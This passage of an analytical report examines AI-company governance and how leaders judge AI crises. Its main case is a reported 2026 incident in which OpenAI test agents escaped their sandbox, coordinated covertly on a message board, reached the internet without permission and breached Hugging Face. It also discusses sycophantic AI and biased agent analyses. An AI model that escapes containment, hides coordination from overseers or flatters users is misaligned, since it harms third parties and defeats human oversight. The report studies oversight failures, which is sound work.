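The duty offers weaker protection against a danger that mainly threatens people outside the company. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, for losses to the company, so directors have less legal reason to look for a harm that would cost the company little. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider the people their business affects, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that requirement.

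### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board had unusual freedom to put safety before profit, because it ran a nonprofit that controlled the business and most of its members owned no shares. On 17 November four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

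Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its main investor, had offered them jobs. Altman was back within a week. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and were willing to use it, but they could not run the company without its staff. The employees may have had good reasons to trust Altman, though many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. The directors weakened their position by giving staff and investors almost no explanation.

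OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the old board's dismissal of Altman. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require removal. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the dismissal was not a clear case of a board trying to stop a dangerous project. Outsiders cannot check WilmerHale's explanation because OpenAI did not publish the full report.

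A board that can only dismiss the chief executive may hesitate to act on a moderate risk, since the dismissal could wreck the company. A narrower power, such as halting the release of a model, is easier to use. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board would have this power.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

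OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models breached Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the report and OpenAI's reply that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its story.

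Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the original article, which the outlet published without asking OpenAI for comment, Constantin argued that no team had a full view of the dangers any more. OpenAI says that these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

Specialists who work closely with the engineers may notice more than a separate team would. But if each sees only a moderate warning sign, somebody has to combine them, as in the earlier example of three executives who each knew of a different warning sign. Jain could do that. Whether the new arrangement is weaker depends on what the specialists tell Jain, whether Jain can delay a release, and whether the board hears from Jain directly, and much less on whether the team keeps its name.

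### Control of Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to keep its directors independent through its ownership rules. Its filing to sell shares to the public divides control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company that the co-founders own carries 50.1% of the vote.

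The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their shares, as each has pledged to do. They lose it once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control. This could protect safety by preventing investors from forcing a faster release, but it also prevents them from overruling the founders if they are worried about safety. The main check on the judgement of the founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is therefore a board whose majority the trustees choose.

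Trustees without shares have less to gain from a risky release, but this independence does not give them information or expertise. The events at OpenAI also suggest that their legal power may not be enough. If the Trust's directors tried to overrule the founders on a popular project, the outcome could depend on whom the staff supported.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can check a company's public claims if the company shows them the evidence. The evaluator METR did this with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. One question was whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a warning threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI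 is plausibly the cause.

The public report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

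A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement was literally consistent with that indicator, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold. Managers do much the same thing when they soften bad news on its way to a chief executive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

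The acceleration is hard to measure. In a separate assessment in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a benchmark analysis covering all developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic could honestly have believed in August that it was below the threshold. On 10 November it announced in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

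METR had far better access than most outsiders. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and saw internal data. They took no payment, although the company let them use its models for free. But readers cannot check much of their work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

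That is a legitimate reason, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the danger worse. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and how they affected its conclusions. A financial auditor also sees private records and publishes only an opinion, but it works to legal standards that METR does not have, and a company cannot choose to show it nothing.

Review can still improve a company's reasoning. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. In May, METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that this argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR also said it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys like Anthropic's. It published two versions of the review, and the second took account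 of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

The August report also contained bad news that no outsider had forced Anthropic to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one disclosure, that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for 11 months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was impressed that the company had revealed so much, provided it had not left out the worst. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could confirm that it had not.

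### The White House accord

American policy has relied mainly on companies' cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the policy had no mandatory safety requirements and focused on cybersecurity and national security.

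The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline, so companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

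The banks' experience suggests that a safety team needs a senior leader and a board committee that understands its reports. The auditors will also need access to evidence. The accord's value will depend partly on what happens when they report a serious failing, because a voluntary promise gives the government little to enforce.

Companies that hire their own auditors can also favour lenient ones. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Governments could apply the same payment rules to AI auditors, although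 the danger of an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution.

### When oversight does harm

Oversight takes time, which may be scarce in a crisis. In the earlier example, a halt costs $50 million and the harm would cost $2 billion. If management needs the board's approval to halt, the board takes five days to meet, and the risk of harm grows by half a percentage point a day, waiting adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk. That raises the expected loss by $50 million, as much as the halt would cost.

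A company can avoid most of this delay by letting managers halt a project on their own authority but requiring the board's approval to restart it. Restarting would still be slow, which is a drawback, especially if the halted system protects people, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do.

Strict supervision may also lead a chief executive to hide problems. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled this in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for directors to interfere, so a board that interferes a lot may learn less. In their model, shareholders are sometimes better off with a board that is friendly to management. This argument is weaker if directors can also get information from safety staff and outside evaluators.

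Oversight can also become a formality. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint risk managers without real power just to satisfy supervisors. Their results are evidence against this for banks in general, but a particular company could still do it. An empty review may be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have asked questions. An AI company's directors might take a clean audit as proof that a model is safe, even if the auditor checked only whether the company followed its own procedures.

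Independence and competence can also conflict. Many of the people who best understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it, own shares in them or hope to work for them. A board of outsiders may miss technical dangers that insiders would notice but might excuse. Directors with no ties to the industry can hire their own technical advisers, but they need to be able to tell when those advisers are wrong.

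## Decision makers in simulated AI crises and with AI advisers

Few leaders have faced an AI crisis, so most of the evidence on how they might misjudge one comes from studies of other dangers. The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which officials and experts respond to a simulated AI crisis. Researchers have also run experiments on how people make decisions when the attacker or adviser is an AI.

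### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs two-hour exercises that simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. Ten to 16 players take the roles of its members, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND has since reported hundreds of runs on its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

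*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks and taking over factories.

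Players found it very hard to choose a response without knowing who or what was behind the attack. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should prepare to block Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

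The stopping rule doesn't solve this problem, because a leader can know the danger is far above the threshold and still not know what to halt. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted the government had the means. A failure to halt for lack of means would reflect poor preparation more than impaired judgement at the time.

Players' existing opinions also shaped their advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report from the same series, describes six runs of another scenario. American intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety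 were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Since the two groups started from different beliefs, their disagreement doesn't show that either reasoned badly.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The advice depended partly on whether players thought AI had transformed biological threats or only strengthened existing ones.

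*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer the government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one instead of responding. They also had no independent way to test the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks.

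Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting a failure by the government, which had funded the developer. That could have led to escalation of commitment, but the exercises cannot show whether it did. To find out, RAND would have needed to run other sessions in which the government had not funded the developer.

Players often complained that there was no plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington in April 2025 in which players received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and RAND's players said much the same.

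RAND's method is better for learning what officials would ask than how well they would judge. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and analysts picked out the issues on which the recommendations seemed to depend. Nobody scored the decisions or compared the groups with others who played under different conditions. Threat rigidity, for example, predicts that threatened leaders will use less information, whereas these players kept asking for more. But asking for more carries no risk in a game, where nobody can die because of the delay.

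### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. In this exercise, teams played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies competing to build very powerful AI. Each turn, every team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort without knowing what the others were doing, and a facilitator decided what happened. The players included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies, and nearly all the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

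The facilitators reported that company teams repeatedly stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and that government teams made policy slowly, usually in reaction to events. They also reported that teams repeatedly stole each other's AI models and research secrets, and that the side losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

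The facilitators also drew conclusions about the real world, for example that good outcomes almost always require rivals to cooperate, and they became more worried about a war over AI. These are the opinions of three people who ran a game they had helped to design.

Even the account of what players did relies heavily on memory, because the facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also strongly influenced events, for example by deciding how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. The game sets up a race from the start, so it can show how people behave in a race but not whether real leaders would enter one.

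### What games leave out

Players in these games do not fear for their families, go days without sleep, or risk losing a career or a fortune. For example, a player who runs an imaginary AI company can give up its lead without losing any shares. A two-hour session may not cause much stress either, just as the detailed combat simulation mentioned earlier did not.

The games also remove most of the ways bad news can fail to reach leaders. In RAND's exercises an expert briefs everyone at once and answers their questions, while a real minister depends on officials who may be afraid to speak. Real leaders could therefore do worse than the players, though they could also do better because they would have large staffs, more time and a much stronger reason to take the problem seriously.

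### Security professionals facing an AI attacker

In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem*, Whyte (2025) tested whether security professionals decide differently when the attacker is an AI. They all had to respond to a foreign government's interference in an election. One group learned that human hackers were responsible, another that the hackers had some help from AI, and a third that an AI was directing the operation.

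Almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part, according to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works. Whyte's own summary mentions only participants from across the United States.

Professionals who faced the AI-directed attack tended to doubt their training, hesitate and ask for more intelligence, while those in the other two groups generally followed their training. But the few participants who believed that AI could completely replace their profession acted without restraint and made decisions that went against their training.

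Hesitation over such an unfamiliar attack does not necessarily show impaired judgement, if waiting does little harm. The recklessness of the smaller group is more worrying but harder to explain. Whyte could assign participants a type of attack but not a belief about AI, so those who expected AI to replace them may have been bolder to begin with. Experience and education influenced how participants handled the AI-assisted attack but made no difference when an AI was in charge. This is a reason to doubt that skills from familiar emergencies will carry over to an AI crisis.

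### Experts and language models in a wargame

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, play a wargame about a clash between the United States and China. AI models played it separately. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group met many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Teams advised the president by choosing from 21 actions over two moves, and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

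The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was much less accurate. They also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, although China's reaction in the second move did. The experts may have given too little weight to the AI's reliability, but an experiment with 48 teams could easily miss a moderate effect.

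The AI models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

The models were poor at imitating disagreement. When Lamparth and colleagues had them write out a team's discussion, the imaginary players kept up a "farcical harmony". Describing those players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's decisions. A leader who used one of these models to act out a debate among advisers would have heard little dissent.

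### Automation bias

Leaders already use AI for advice in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that an AI system called Maven brought information to senior American commanders within minutes during the war against Iran, a process that used to take hours or days. At that speed, commanders have less time to check the information.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's good advice. Kahn and colleagues compared the two in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst,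 then suggested an answer that was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their own.

The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. The totals used for these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed it, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. Cadets also took more account of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which the public barely considered.

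Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start. They got 77% of the practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI.

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Knowing more about AI did not itself predict who would resist wrong advice, so if training helps, practice in making decisions may matter more than lessons about AI. The cadets were about 22 years old, and nobody has run the same test on generals or ministers.

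Cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct AI advice. Both groups kept their first answer after receiving it in about 45% of the rounds. That figure may exaggerate their distrust. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it may include people who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it.

A more accurate adviser can make automation bias worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The more accurate machine may still lead to fewer wrong decisions. Suppose one AI is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of decisions go wrong. If another AI is wrong 1% of the time and its user catches nothing, only 1% go wrong. But the second AI's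 errors may be concentrated in unfamiliar situations, such as the start of a new kind of crisis, when its user has already stopped checking.

### Agreeable AI

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like agreement. Chief executives who receive more flattery from colleagues tend to think more highly of their own judgement, and experiments suggest that an agreeable AI has a similar effect on its users.

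*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. After a short conversation about politics with an agreeable chatbot, participants held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect. But participants preferred the agreeable chatbot, which they considered unbiased, and thought the challenging one was highly biased.

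The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused the change in certainty, while their validation of users mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A leader who tells an AI to leave out compliments may therefore still become overconfident.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked 557 people to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers, using examples from an AI. In tasks of this kind, someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess that the numbers must go up by two. If the AI then offers 8, 10, 12, the guess feels right but hasn't been tested, because those numbers would also fit the rule "any even numbers". An ordinary AI model hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People discovered the true rule about five times as often when the examples were chosen at random from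 those that fitted it.

An AI company's chief executive could make the same mistake by asking an AI for evidence that a new system is safe. The answer might be entirely true and still reveal little about whether the system is dangerous. Suppose the chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 5%. An impartial adviser approves 90% of harmless systems and 20% of those that would cause a disaster, so its approval should lower the estimate to about 1.2%, below the 2.5% threshold in the earlier example. Approval from an AI that agrees with whatever its user hopes is not evidence, so the estimate should stay at 5%.

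Sycophancy may also make people less willing to correct a mistake. Myra Cheng and colleagues describe two experiments with 1,604 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People who consulted a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more than other participants trusted a less agreeable one.

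These experiments used members of the public and dealt with politics and personal quarrels, which are very different from a decision to halt an AI project. An executive also has expert staff who can raise points an AI leaves out, although a confident executive may not listen to them.

### Prior beliefs in AI agents

An AI's answer can also depend on assumptions that its user never sees. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents identical data under different labels, in 1,800 runs. In a medical task, the agents had to work out whether an exposure caused a type of throat cancer. The exposure was labelled as alcohol in some runs and Covid-19 vaccination in others. When asked beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol as the more likely cause. Yang had built a harmful effect into the data, but an agent could find a smaller effect, or none, if it wrongly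 adjusted for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure.

Claude Opus 4.8 settled on an analysis with that mistake in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs. It also kept working longer after reaching the correct result when the label was vaccination, much as people in Ditto and Lopez's experiment retested when a paper strip gave bad news.

Yang then changed the data so that there was no harmful effect, but the same mistake would make one appear. With this version, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 sometimes settled on the mistaken analysis for alcohol but never for vaccines, and Claude avoided it for both. GPT-5.6 Sol never settled on it for either topic in either version of the data, so the problem is not inevitable.

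Similar differences appeared on other topics. The agents reported more manipulation in an election when the data was labelled Venezuelan than when it was labelled American. They also tended to give an invasion better odds when it was labelled Turkey and Cyprus rather than China and Taiwan.

Yang considers the evidence for motivated reasoning only suggestive, and prior knowledge about vaccines can be a good reason to interpret the data differently. The behaviour also looks more like confirmation bias, because nothing shows that the agents wanted the conclusions they favoured to be true.

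A government trying to trace a cyberattack, as in RAND's exercise, might still get a different answer from an AI depending on which country's name appeared in the files. One precaution is to repeat the analysis with the names removed. Precise instructions also help. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, it found the harmful effect in 46% of the vaccine runs, up from 12%, but in every alcohol run.

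### When AI advice improves judgement

AI advice can also correct people's errors. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Those who could consult an advanced AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped, perhaps because discussing the question made people think harder. This is encouraging for leaders who must estimate the probability of harm, although there is far less past experience to draw on for questions about an AI escaping human control.

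AI can weaken even strongly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans each talk with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

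An AI's instructions probably have a large effect on whether it corrects a leader's bias or reinforces it. Costello's team told the AI to argue back, but a chief executive can choose an assistant that agrees, and Rathje's results suggest that many would. A board could have someone other than the chief executive write the instructions and ask the AI for the best case against a release. Leaders can also write down their own estimate before consulting the AI, which makes it easier to see whether its advice changed their minds and why.

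### Factors still to test

Researchers have tested automation bias and sycophancy directly in cadets and members of the public, but not in chief executives or ministers. Whyte tested how professionals respond to an AI attacker, but did not test the effects of acute stress. RAND's exercises touch on threat rigidity, motivated reasoning and escalation of commitment, but do not separate them from reasonable disagreement.

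None of these studies tests how sleep loss, upward silence, groupthink, pluralistic ignorance, near misses or weak boards affect leaders in an AI crisis. RAND could easily test some of these effects in an exercise by collecting players' private estimates before the discussion, giving each player a different part of the briefing, or telling half the groups about an earlier safeguard failure that did no harm. Exhaustion and the fear of losing a job are much harder to create in a two-hour game, so evidence on them will have to come mainly from real incidents.

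## The warnings before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026

The best-documented real incident so far began during safety testing at OpenAI. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, several of the company's models left their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, and two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach.

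Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and a shorter account titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The exception is the employees' warning, which The New York Times uncovered.

### What staff and leaders knew

The two employees e-mailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters saw the e-mails, but only the two employees, speaking anonymously, are cited for the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures.

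In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Agents that were supposed to work alone were using it to contact each other. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI disclosed both observations in its technical report, but it is not publicly known whom the team told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test and linked it to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's report attributes this decision to them and not to any executive.

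Late on 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out a piece of shared software. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software. The responders took it offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew of. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer, and on 7 July it restarted its hacking tests.

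The leaders in charge of the response on 5 and 6 July apparently did not understand the incident. OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But the team in May and the responders in June had both seen the board.

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

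OpenAI's security tool raised a new alert on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

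### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI published two slightly different judgements of the early signals on the same day. In the technical report it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account it wrote that they "should have", and admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. Only the second wording amounts to admitting a mistake, since it may still have been reasonable to ignore a signal that could have prompted action.

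OpenAI also called the incident an outlier that needed several things to go wrong together, including impossible test questions and unusually persistent models. It said the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it could take several specialist teams.

The defence that the warnings are clear only in hindsight is partly right. The dated list at the end of the technical report includes 18 actions by agents before the outage on 4 July. Anyone reading it now sees a steady build-up to an attack, but investigators reconstructed most of this afterwards. However, the list covers technical events and leaves out the sighting in May and the alert in June, the two events that matter most for judging the people involved.

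Critics think OpenAI had enough evidence at the time. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list the warnings of May, June and July as missed chances to spot the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the stronger claim that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team at OpenAI did know, which makes the company responsible for what it did with the information but does not show that any executive had heard about it.

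The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was harsher. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he responded to the ignored e-mails by calling for OpenAI's management to be replaced, and for its board to be held liable if it did nothing. Those e-mails are the only part of the record known to have reached top executives before the breach.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that a company can check what its agents are doing by analysing their logs, and that he did not understand why leading AI developers failed to do so. The writer Cal Newport disputes that the models went rogue. He argues that they did what a hacking test requires, and that the problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". If he is right, OpenAI could have prevented the breach without any new insight into AI, which makes the lapse harder to excuse.

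### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 long records of what individual agents had done and thought. They couldn't read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

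OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators examined dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore excluded the sighting in May and OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and it was not their job to confirm its contents.

The review is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it contains almost none about how people at OpenAI made decisions. No outsider has confirmed who saw the message board in May, what the on-call staff considered on 27 June, or what leaders knew on 5 July.

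METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the review's conclusions. The investigators also acknowledged that they knew a harsh review might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

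Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers, but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. OpenAI did give the investigators more data when they pointed out gaps. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the extra data greatly changed their understanding of the agents' aims, which suggests that a shorter review would have got a lot wrong.

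Legal action may produce more evidence about the people involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and The Next Web reports that 15 states have told the company to preserve documents. Internal messages written before 11 July would be far more useful than later recollections.

### Silence or scattered information?

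Two employees took their concerns directly to OpenAI's leaders, so upward silence is a poor explanation for the e-mails. Other staff had complained before them. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people said that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

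The May sighting looks more like a case of silence, because the leaders handling the outage in July did not know what it meant. But the team may have told a manager who did not pass the news on, or recorded the sighting as a research problem that security staff never saw. No public evidence suggests that the team was afraid to speak.

A likelier explanation is that the information was scattered. One group had seen forbidden internet access, another had seen suspicious network activity, and a third was dealing with an outage. Each could regard what it saw as a limited problem. Experiments show that groups whose members hold different facts can easily fail to put them together, even when nobody is hiding anything. Vaughan found similar gaps in information between parts of NASA.

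Reassuring staff that they may speak freely would do little for a team that did not know its observation mattered to anyone else. OpenAI has instead promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. These rules address the problem of scattered information, but they would not have helped the two employees whose e-mails did reach the right people.

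### Did executives dismiss a good warning?

The executives' reply to the e-mails is the clearest sign that they dismissed dissent. They reportedly cited the release schedule, which has no bearing on whether a model is properly supervised, and did not argue that the monitoring was adequate.

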